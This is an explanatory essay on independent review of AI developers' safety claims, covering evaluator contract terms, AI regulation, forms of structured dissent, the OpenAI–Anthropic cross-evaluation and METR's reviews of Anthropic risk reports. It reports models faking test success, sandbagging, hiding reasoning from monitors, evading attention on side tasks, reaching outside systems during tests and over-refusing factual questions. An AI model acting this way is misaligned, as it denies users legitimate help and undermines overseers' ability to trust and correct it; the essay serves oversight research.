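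The November report does not show how Anthropic's October terms will work, because McCandlish said the project was separate from embedded evaluation and began well before it. Under the October terms, METR could have challenged a redaction that fell outside the narrow categories. Keeping useful research findings from competitors is a much broader purpose than protecting customer data, legal advice or details of architecture. The first disputed redaction in a report by METR's embedded team will show how narrow the categories are in practice.

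### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, evaluators still depend mostly on these voluntary agreements. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate and adversarially test them, but does not require outsiders to do this. Developers that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

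California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer can comply by reporting that it used none. The law is stricter about redactions. A developer that removes material from the documents it must publish has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not require outside audits either. Illinois will require them from 2028.

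Evaluators have started to write their own standards. METR (2025) refers to AEF-1, a general standard for third-party evaluations that covers independence, access and transparency. In November 2026, however, OpenAI said that no standards yet existed for embedded work. A developer and an evaluator can write a standard like AEF-1 into their contract without waiting for legislation.

### A model set of terms

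The terms below are for an external evaluator working inside a developer's organization for several weeks. The exact periods are suggestions and could be shorter for a small engagement.

| Matter | Term | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The evaluator may read everything that the developer's own risk team can read, apart from a written list of exceptions. | If the developer has to select each document, it may leave out the important one, even by accident. |
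| Models | The evaluator may test the most capable internal model and the final version of any model due for release, and keeps its test questions secret. | An early version may behave differently, and a developer that has seen the questions may train on them. |
| Interviews | The evaluator may approach any employee and speak to them without a manager or observer present. | Employees are more likely to admit a problem if nobody is listening on the company's behalf. |
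| Duration | The contract sets a minimum period, which the evaluator may extend if records arrive late. | Otherwise, the developer could run out the clock by delaying records. |
| Confidentiality | The evaluator meets a named security standard, and its staff may not work for a competitor for the length of the visit. | The developer's secrets are protected, but the evaluator's organisation can still compare companies. |
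| Redactions | The developer may remove only listed kinds of information and must give a reason for each removal. A second reader with access to the full text settles disputes. | A right to remove anything confidential would cover most of what the evaluator learns. |
| Publication | The developer has ten working days to point out factual errors, after which the evaluator may publish. The report includes these terms and any refusals of access. | The developer can correct mistakes but not delay the report until after a launch. |
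| Withdrawal | Either side may leave, but once testing has begun the evaluator may say publicly who left and when. | A company should not be able to hide an alarming result by leaving. |

Some findings would be dangerous to publish after ten days, such as a working method for bypassing a safeguard that millions of people could attack. For these, the contract can allow a longer delay with a fixed end date, so the developer has time to repair the safeguard but can't postpone publication indefinitely. The evaluator should still be free to announce at once that it has found a serious problem, and to give the full details to the board and, where the law allows, to a regulator.

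Few evaluators have the bargaining power to get every term they want. Those that have to compromise should insist on the right to publish the terms of the agreement. Readers can make allowances for a six-week visit without interviews if they know about it, but they will overrate the findings if the contract bars the evaluator from disclosing those limits.

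## Choosing a form of challenge: assigned critics, real dissenters and joint tests

Good contract terms give a reviewer access but don't specify how the reviewer should challenge the developer's claims. Researchers have studied four ways to do this. Suppose a developer plans to release a coding agent because its staff believe a monitor will catch any sabotage.

In devil's advocacy, a manager assigns a critic to find the plan's weakest assumptions and present objections. The critic needn't believe the objections or propose anything better. The team then revises the plan or defends it. In dialectical inquiry, a second group starts from opposite assumptions, such as that the monitor will miss most sabotage, and works out a rival plan, perhaps to release the agent but not let it change live systems. The two groups then debate in front of the decision-maker. Cosier, who compared the two methods,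 saw the rival plan as the fundamental difference between them and thought a devil's advocate might bring the same benefits without one.

Authentic dissent comes from people who believe the plan is wrong. A manager can't assign it, but can find those people and give them time, data and a hearing. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and record in advance what each result would mean.

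### Assigned criticism compared with consensus

Experiments on these methods can show what disagreement causes, unlike surveys of teams. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus-seeking in a laboratory study of business strategy. Groups using either method produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

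Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, offered the explanation that arguing apparently helped groups use what their more capable members knew. Groups that used either form of structured conflict did significantly better than the average of their own members, whereas consensus groups did not. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments, which De Dreu and Weingart cite, likewise found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not.

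It is less clear which of the two methods is better. The 1986 study found that dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* found the reverse in 25 groups working on a complex planning task, though the groups with a devil's advocate took longer. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a management game. Dialectical inquiry left the simulated companies better placed for the long term than devil's advocacy or consensus did. Participants also liked it best, contrary to the earlier experiments.

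These were mostly small studies of business planning, and none required participants to find a hidden flaw in a technical test. They give much stronger support for having some organised opposition than for preferring either method, so a developer can choose on practical grounds. Dialectical inquiry needs a second group able to write a credible plan, and is wasted when there is only one serious option.

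### Why a sincere critic may be harder to ignore

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether a critic's sincerity matters. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) includes her account of an experiment in which people considered how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant read arguments that she believed came from other members, but that the experimenters had prepared, and learned that two of the others shared her preference for a low award. Another member, B, either agreed as well or argued for a high award. Some participants believed that this was B's real opinion, and others that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same either way. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

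*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that an earlier comparison of the two had suggested that a devil's advocate mainly prompts people to shore up their initial view. The 2001 study compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real opinion nobody knew. It measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, so even a critic who believed the assigned argument was less effective than one who raised it unprompted.

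In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A role-player has no opinion to give up, so the team may treat the exchange as a formality. She adds that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, and that a single dissenter frees others to think for themselves even if the dissenter is wrong.

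In Nemeth's experiments the critic had only arguments, but a reviewer of an AI system can often produce evidence. A monitor that misses 9 of 20 attacks is equally weak whether the person who ran them was a real sceptic or was assigned the role. Sincerity probably matters most for questions of judgment, such as whether ambiguous results justify the word "low" in a risk report.

A developer can look for sincere critics before the discussion starts. It could ask 12 engineers to write down privately how likely they think it is that the safety claim is wrong. If nine answer below 5%, two say 10% and one says 40%, the engineer who said 40% should lead the challenge. A 2002 study by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, which De Dreu and Weingart mention, supports this approach. It found that teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before they met. The engineers will answer honestly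 only if they feel safe doing so. If all 12 say below 5%, the developer can look for a doubter outside the company. If it can't find one, it can assign someone to act as a critic.

### Opponents who design a test together

Sincere opponents can argue for years without settling anything. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes how two psychologists with opposing views, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman, tried running experiments together instead, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter.

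Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about an error people make when they read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned about discrimination. People asked how many of 100 people like Linda are "bank tellers and feminists" give a higher number than people asked how many are bank tellers. The number should not be higher, because everyone who is both is also a bank teller. Kahneman thought that people judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist. Hertwig thought that many people take "and" to include anyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He proposed the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" and predicted that the error would disappear. Kahneman accepted the phrase but predicted that the error would persist.

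The table gives the average estimates. Different people judged each phrase, and the number of unrelated categories they also judged, such as high school teachers, varied between experiments.

| Experiment | Unrelated categories | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, planned jointly | 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Second, proposed by Hertwig | 0 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
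| Third, proposed by Kahneman | 5 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment came out as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig suspected that the unrelated category had interfered, and when he removed it, the results matched his own prediction. Kahneman then added five such categories, and the error returned. None of the three had expected this pattern. Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that people could overcome their reliance on resemblance under some conditions he had not foreseen. Neither gave up his theory. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias, when it occurs*, a later replication with 1,032 participants, favours Kahneman on the disputed point.

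Kahneman and his colleagues acknowledged in an erratum that Edwin Locke had already used a similar method with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez. Kahneman used the method again with Matthew Killingsworth, whose data contradicted his finding that happiness stops rising above a certain income. In 2023, with Mellers helping again, they concluded that it levels off only among the unhappiest people. These cases are too few to show how often opponents change their minds, but in both, the two sides ended with narrower claims than they started with.

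Mellers and colleagues drew up a protocol based on their experience. Each side names results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and says how it would interpret a result it didn't expect. The arbiter records these statements so that nobody can misremember them later. Both sides accept that the first study will be inconclusive and that each may propose one more. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate. Mellers and colleagues also advise working quickly, to agreed deadlines, because delay causes conflict.

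### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company switched off some of its external safety filters for the other's tests.

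Both companies worked through the public programming interface, so they could see how the models behaved but couldn't check either company's safety claims against its internal records. Anthropic's researchers couldn't test GPT-5, which wasn't yet available, or use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning. They also left out o3-pro because it didn't work with their tools.

Anthropic found no model severely misaligned, and judged OpenAI's o3 to be as well aligned as its own models or better. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which, in simulated conversations, gave detailed help with making drugs and planning attacks, often after a simple direct request. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed the right instructions well when a user's request conflicted with the operator's, but refused up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy.

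Some of the results depended as much on the tests as on the models. In one of OpenAI's tests, its automatic grader rated the Claude models slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). After reading many of the failures, OpenAI's staff attributed most of the gap to the grader, which tended to mark a tactful refusal as compliance. Human testers had developed the test of conflicting instructions by attacking OpenAI's own models, so Claude's high scores may be partly due to nobody having searched for its weaknesses. Anthropic's researchers had OpenAI's models call tools in an unfamiliar text format, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of transcripts.

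Both companies disclosed these problems and declined to draw precise comparisons. They swapped results before publication to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings, but each chose its own tests, so the exercise was closer to authentic dissent than to adversarial collaboration. If the two teams had agreed on the graders and tool formats first, they could have avoided some of these errors.

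Anthropic and OpenAI had different testing habits, and OpenAI found it useful to have a rival test its models in scenarios outside its usual priorities, such as whistleblowing. A competitor also has no commercial reason to be lenient, unlike an auditor who hopes for repeat business. But competition also limited the companies' cooperation. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken a ban on using Claude to improve competing products, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the events were unrelated. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising, and thought publishing tests for anyone to use would reach more developers.

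Repeating the joint test has proved difficult. In September 2026, Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described talks on a binding agreement under which each company could test the other's commercial models but not keep the data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports at second hand that the companies drafted contracts but then dropped the deal for unknown reasons. He suggests several obstacles, including the risk that a tester could use a rival's answers to train a cheaper copy of the model, and the enormous liability a company could face if it released a model despite a rival's written warning. Antitrust law may be another. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that a lawsuit already accuses four developers of colluding to slow their progress, though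 the accord may make cooperation on safety easier.

Elon Musk wants to go further and let competitors test each model before its release. They could publish any problem that the developer left uncorrected, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Les IA les plus avancées cherchent "à échapper à leurs contraintes"* (2026). La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that his rivals had not agreed by mid-September. The threat of publication would pressure developers to fix the problems found, but two companies that expect to test each other every few months might go easy on each other. An independent evaluator could reduce this risk and the risk of copying by running the rival's tests itself and keeping the model's answers to itself.

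### Which form suits which situation

| Situation | Form | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees and the decision is close | Devil's advocacy | A critic with time to run tests as well as argue |
| There are two serious options, such as full release and release with fewer permissions | Dialectical inquiry | A second group able to write a credible plan |
| The evidence is ambiguous and someone doubts the conclusion | Authentic dissent | A hearing before the team commits itself |
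| The two sides predict different measurable results | Adversarial collaboration | An arbiter and enough time for at least one follow-up |
| The developer's own tests may share a blind spot | Tests by a rival or outside evaluator | Tools that work properly with the developer's model |

A developer can combine these forms. A sincere dissenter may be the best person to find an objection, and a joint test may be the best way to resolve it, although no test can settle how much risk is acceptable.

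### A safety claim turned into a test

A developer's draft risk report might state that its coding agent "almost never" fakes success, for example by editing a test its program fails. Models differ widely in this respect. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, measured how often they cheat on evaluations across 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*.

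Nobody can disprove "almost never", so the reviewer asks the developer's engineer for a number. She expects the agent to fake success in about 1% of tasks it cannot complete. The reviewer expects at least 5%. Before running anything, they sign these terms:

1. An arbiter commissions 400 different coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly but easy to fake. Both sides inspect 20 further tasks from the same source and confirm that they are realistic. Neither sees the 400.
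2. Every run in which the agent reports success counts as a fake. Two people who don't know the thresholds read all the transcripts.
3. With 8 fakes or fewer, the reviewer drops the objection. With 14 or more, the developer withdraws the claim. With 9 to 13, each side may propose one more experiment.
4. If the agent remarks in more than 40 runs that the task looks like a test, a low count settles nothing, but a high count still stands.
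5. The developer publishes the count whatever it is.

The first and fourth terms address the excuses each side would be most tempted to make afterwards, that the tasks were unrealistic or that the agent behaved unusually well during the test. The thresholds come from the two predictions. If the true rate is 1%, the agent has about a 98% chance of producing 8 fakes or fewer. If it is 5%, the chance of 8 or fewer falls to about 0.2%, and the chance of 14 or more is about 94%. These figures assume that the tasks are independent. Repeating 25 scenarios 16 times each would break that assumption, because the agent might fail every version of the same scenario.

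Even a result of 8 faked successes would not prove the engineer's figure of 1%, since a true rate of 3% could easily produce it. The two sides therefore also agree on the sentence that will replace "almost never" if the agent passes with 8: "The agent faked success in 8 of 400 impossible tasks, so its true rate on such tasks is probably below 4%."

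## Running the review, from written claims to a list of rated objections

A risk report contains dozens of claims, while a joint test can settle one, such as how often an agent fakes success. A reviewer with a few weeks has to choose which claims to examine and tell readers how much each doubt matters. METR's five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, published between October 2025 and November 2026, are among the best-documented examples of such reviews. In outline, the reviewer breaks the report into claims, requests evidence, has the developer confirm its key assumptions, checks the answers with staff, rates each claim, exchanges drafts with the developer and publishes a list of objections.

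### Breaking the report into claims

The reviewer needs a list of statements that could prove false. Anthropic had already written much of this list in its October 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It made three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. It also examined nine pathways by which sabotage might lead to a catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. METR rated these claims and the report's overall conclusions, 16 claims in all.

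If the developer has not set out its claims, the reviewer has to write them out. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, concerns the danger that AI systems could take over research and development. METR's staff picked five statements that they thought Anthropic's argument depended on, and paraphrased or combined some of them. A reviewer who does this should show the developer the list first, to avoid spending a week rebutting something the developer never meant. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, needs less of this work because its section on misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) has eight numbered claims, two of them divided into four subclaims each.

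Vague claims are hard to review. In the pilot, METR's staff asked how complex a "complex" task had to be, and suggested defining complexity by task length. They also asked Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would change Anthropic's conclusion if it turned out to be wrong.

A claim can also be missing. Anthropic's 2025 argument depended partly on no other major AI developer using Claude on a large scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, listed what had to stay true for the assessment to cover later models, but left out this assumption. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) pointed to the earlier report and asked Anthropic to restore the assumption. Comparing a new report with the previous one takes an hour or two and is one of the few easy ways to notice an omission.

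### Requesting evidence

For the pilot, METR received existing documents and both written and spoken answers. The documents included sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 was below one of the company's capability thresholds. METR also got permission to ask Apollo Research what it had seen when it tested an early version of the model. After reviewing this material, METR's staff asked for more detail on five points, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report, and how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessors. On computing power, Anthropic shared estimates and some of the method behind them, but METR could not directly verify the figures.

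It helps to record, for each piece of evidence, whether the reviewer read the raw data, read the developer's summary of it, or only heard the developer's answer. A conclusion that depends on the developer's answer deserves less confidence.

Gathering the material a reviewer requests can uncover problems before the reviewer reads any of it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its staff had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. By 30 July they had found three incidents in which it gained access to other organisations' real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, they found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found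 no others as serious.

When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in February and March, its staff were somewhat reassured that the model had been in public use for weeks with no known major incident. The January break-in did not contradict this, because it happened in a test, but Anthropic did not learn of it for about another seven months. In the 2025 pilot, METR had already advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents if it wanted to use the lack of known incidents as evidence. A reviewer who reads that a company knows of no incidents should ask how it searched and how many records it left out.

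### The assurance checklist and the interviews

Early in the pilot, METR sent Anthropic ten assumptions and asked whether it could confirm each one, with a brief explanation. METR calls this an assurance checklist, and had used a similar one with OpenAI for GPT-5. In plainer words, the assumptions included these:

- Nobody trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability.
- The model has no surprising innovation, such as a shared notepad for many copies of it, that METR has not heard about.
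- Training did not directly penalise the model for reasoning openly about misbehaviour.
- Nobody has seen the model deliberately do badly in a test, at any stage of its training.
- METR's access is good enough to get results close to the best that Anthropic has seen.

Reviewers rely on assumptions like these whether or not they write them down. For example, a reviewer who takes a low test score as evidence that a model lacks an ability is assuming that the model didn't do badly on purpose. Writing the assumption down gives someone at the company a reason to check it, and makes it harder to mislead the reviewer by staying silent.

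The checklist's weakness is that several items concern only what the company knows, so an engineer can honestly confirm that there is "no known reason" to doubt a result even if nobody has looked for one. A better form might offer three answers: "we checked", "we believe so but have not checked" and "we cannot confirm this".

METR cannot publish Anthropic's answers. To check them for misrepresentation, its staff asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could approach the volunteers and other employees privately. By the end of its review, METR had managed to interview one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the checklist.

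One interview is a weak check. If a checklist answer is wrong, and one in five of the relevant employees knows this and would mention it, then interviewing one employee chosen at random would give METR a 20% chance of finding the mistake. Five interviews would give a 67% chance and ten an 89% chance. Volunteers aren't a random sample, since people with doubts may be unusually keen or reluctant to talk. METR's November 2026 assessment drew on about 15 interviews, which is closer to a useful number, though they served a broader question.

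METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the checklist answers, so that anyone who spotted an error could correct it. This is a good idea, but it conflicts with interviewing people who haven't seen the answers. The simple solution is to hold the interviews before circulating the answers. The wording of a question can also reveal what the company wrote. Asking "Was the training pressure on the model's reasoning negligible?" more or less tells the employee the company's answer, while asking "Which rewards depended on what the model wrote in its reasoning?" does not.

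### An answer that changed the report

The question about training pressure led to the most important correction of the pilot. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, a model may learn to write acceptable reasoning no matter what it is going to do, and its readers will be falsely reassured.

In its first checklist response, Anthropic indicated that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later described how it had dealt with the problem in three of its models in its public documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5.

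METR's staff got this result by asking how large an effect was after the company had called it small, which prompted somebody at Anthropic to check. They did not need to run a test or catch anyone in a lie. Reviewers can ask the same question about any answer containing a word like "negligible", "rare" or "limited".

After the correction, METR still thought in its published review that Opus 4 might show very few signs of misaligned goals in its reasoning, especially if training had put pressure on that reasoning. This made METR slightly less confident in Anthropic's conclusion, but it still considered significant sabotage unlikely because of its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

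### Rating claims and grading objections

For each claim, METR's staff judge whether the reasoning supports it, whether Anthropic has provided the information a reader needs, and whether they themselves agree. Judging agreement separately is useful because a claim can be right even if the argument for it is poor. In the Opus 4.6 review, for instance, METR agreed that the model's limitations would make ambitious harmful actions very difficult, but found significant problems in Anthropic's reasoning. METR was also unsure whether the model could hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, but still agreed that the overall risk was very low.

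Each objection also gets a grade. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but, in the reviewers' opinion, does not overturn the key conclusion. A critical issue is likely to affect the key conclusion.

Two objections from the pilot show the difference between a minor and a significant objection. Anthropic had cited Opus 4's weakness against jailbreaks as a sign that the model was unreliable at complex tasks. METR's staff thought the two had little to do with each other, but considered the issue minor because Anthropic had other evidence of unreliability. Anthropic also had not explained how it judged the difficulty, for a model, of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR rated this significant because current models might be capable of sabotage at a company that took no precautions.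 Readers therefore needed to know what Anthropic's precautions were.

METR gave no objection a critical grade in its first three reviews. A developer can avoid a critical grade even when its evidence is inadequate, because the grade depends on whether the conclusion is right, and a reviewer may have other reasons to believe the conclusion. In the May 2026 review, METR wrote that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show that the risk from automated research was very low. On that evidence alone, METR's staff would probably have disagreed with the conclusion and might have graded some issues as critical. They agreed with it because of METR's own tests and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research.

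Someone deciding whether to release a model has no evidence from months of public use, so it would be clearer to give each objection two grades, one for how much it damages the developer's written argument and one for how much it affects the conclusion given everything known. In May, some objections might have been rated critical on the first and only significant on the second. An executive preparing the next release would learn more from the grade for the written argument.

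### Exchanging drafts

The number of remaining objections is hard to interpret when a developer improves its report in response to a reviewer's draft. An earlier draft of METR's pilot review had 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version had 9 minor and 3 significant. The drop from 23 to 12 does not necessarily mean that Anthropic resolved 11 issues, or 48%.

But METR says some of the issues in the published version were new. If 4 of the 12 were new, then 8 of the original 23 remained and 15 had gone. An issue can also disappear because the reviewer had misunderstood something, or remain but drop from significant to minor. The final count might be low because the developer was less candid, since an honest answer, like the one about training pressure, may give the reviewer something new to object to. A reader would need to follow each objection from the first draft to the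 last to calculate a closure rate, but METR did not publish the earlier draft of the pilot review.

The review process changed for Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared its report on 11 February 2026, and METR's staff returned a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. The next day METR submitted separate reviews of the February and March reports to Anthropic for publication review, and it published both on 12 March. The process took 29 days, compared with 69 for the pilot.

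An appendix to the review of the revised report lists every objection that METR removed. Two were significant. The first was that Anthropic's main argument considered misalignment arising from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for successful behaviour, but said too little about other stages. The second was that the argument did not state clearly, and in a testable form, which abilities a model would need for sabotage. The other six were minor, and included objections to two statements whose reasoning Anthropic had not explained.

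The table compares the first three reviews. For the review of automated research, it shows the updated version.

| | Pilot, October 2025 | Opus 4.6, February report | Opus 4.6, March report | Automated research, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims rated | 16 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Claims with significant problems in the reasoning | 3 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Claims with significant gaps in the information | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
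| Claims METR fully agreed with | 14 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| Significant issues | 3 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Minor issues | 9 | 15 | 9 | 3 |

Anthropic's revision removed 8 of 23 significant and minor issues, but only one of the 15 claims got better ratings. The claim about the model's limited abilities lost one of its two significant issues but kept the same rating. The revision did not resolve METR's two main objections, that the tests of the model's alignment were weak and that Anthropic had shown too little about the upper limit of the model's abilities. These would have been harder to answer in six days because they required new experiments rather than better explanations.

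The rise in significant issues after the pilot is hard to explain from the counts alone. The argument may have been weaker, the model was more capable and so harder to clear, and METR's staff had more practice at finding faults.

METR (2026) advises readers to use its review of the February report, since that review covers what Anthropic originally submitted. METR (2026) gives similar advice about its two reviews published in May. This seems right, because if reviewers published only their final opinion, a developer could submit a careless report, let the reviewers fix it, and then publish it with a favourable review. Readers who see both versions can tell what the developer considered good enough before review.

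METR's staff wrote the updated May review before seeing Anthropic's revised text, and promised another update if the final wording materially affected their opinions. Waiting for the revised text would be safer. METR did improve its procedure in that review by sending Anthropic an itemised list of disagreements on 25 March, almost three weeks before the full draft. Such a list lets a developer start checking facts while the reviewer is still writing.

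### Objections resolved in private

In the Opus 4.6 review, METR labelled some objections "resolved by private correspondence" because Anthropic had answered them to METR's satisfaction, but not in the risk report. METR still described each of these objections, and it disclosed when a private answer had persuaded it to lower a grade. The table follows six objections from the first review to the second.

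| Objection | First grade | Anthropic's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main argument dealt mostly with misalignment from reinforcement learning | Significant | Revised the report | Removed |
| There was too little information on whether training tasks reward seeking power | Significant | Gave METR results of scans and described a human check | Minor |
| The report omitted the score on a test that Anthropic considered unreliable | Minor | Told METR that the score was low, then added information to the report | Removed |
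| The report did not explain why the model refused safety research less often | Minor | Explained the cause to METR | Resolved in private |
| The report relied on a survey of 16 employees | Minor | None recorded | Still minor |
| The report left out the assumption about other developers using Claude | Significant | None recorded | Still significant |

Private answers have clear benefits. Anthropic's staff answered more than two dozen questions, and some of METR's objections arose because it lacked relevant facts. Publishing those objections without the answers would have misled readers. Some answers are also sensitive, so a company might not respond at all if it could only do so publicly.

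But only METR has seen the explanation, so readers of the risk report still don't know why the model refused safety research less often and cannot judge whether METR was right to be satisfied. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included its private answers in the report.

If a reviewer deleted resolved objections, readers might lose useful information, as an exchange between METR and Anthropic shows. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. METR thought that further training could raise the score even more. Anthropic then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained uncaught mistakes.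 METR published both points, so readers can take them into account.

On balance, reviewers should accept private answers, as long as the published review includes the objection, the kind of answer the developer gave and whether the reviewer saw evidence for it. The developer should then move anything that isn't sensitive into its own report, as Anthropic did with the missing test score. In the pilot, by contrast, METR mentioned only that Anthropic had addressed some issues verbally or in writing, so readers don't know which issues were in dispute.

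### A survey of 16 employees

An objection to a survey of Anthropic's staff became much more serious between March and May. Anthropic had relied mainly on this survey to show that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. It reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software.

In March, METR pointed out that five of the 16 had originally answered differently. Three had thought such a replacement likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic's staff then contacted these five, and according to Anthropic, all of them said no. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. It rated this objection as minor, but listed the reliance on a small survey as part of one of its two main disagreements. It recommended tests that could set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

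For the May review, METR obtained the questionnaire and found worse problems. The lowest probability participants could choose was "less than 50%". If all 16 had put the chance at 30%, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, so a survey like this cannot show that a risk is "very low". Participants also read in the opening statement that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether to rule out a dangerous level of ability, and one heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might have nudged people towards lower estimates.

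Anthropic also disclosed in correspondence that one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. In fact, 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one did not answer directly. METR graded the misreporting as a significant issue in its original May review, but removed the issue from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. If METR had published only the updated review, few readers would have noticed that the original statement was wrong.

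METR deserves credit for keeping its objection to the follow-up conversations minor. Anthropic had shared summaries of them, and METR found no reason to think that staff had come under strong pressure. The more serious objections concerned the answer options and whether employees can judge such things at all. METR's staff were sceptical that employees can, because of METR's earlier randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity.

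METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option such as "less than 1%" or a space to write any percentage. Readers couldn't learn about the 50% option from Anthropic's published figure of 0 out of 16, so anyone reviewing a survey should ask for the questionnaire as well as the results. Reviewers should also ask for the instructions given to an automatic grader or the exact prompts used in a test.

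### The two reviews of the August 2026 report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report with very different levels of access. For one section, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". They made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic, including one to their methodology, but did not change any conclusions. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

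That agreement means something different from METR's agreement in March. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic had since raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". A reader who compares only the words "we agree" would miss this increase, so a review should always repeat the exact conclusion it endorses.

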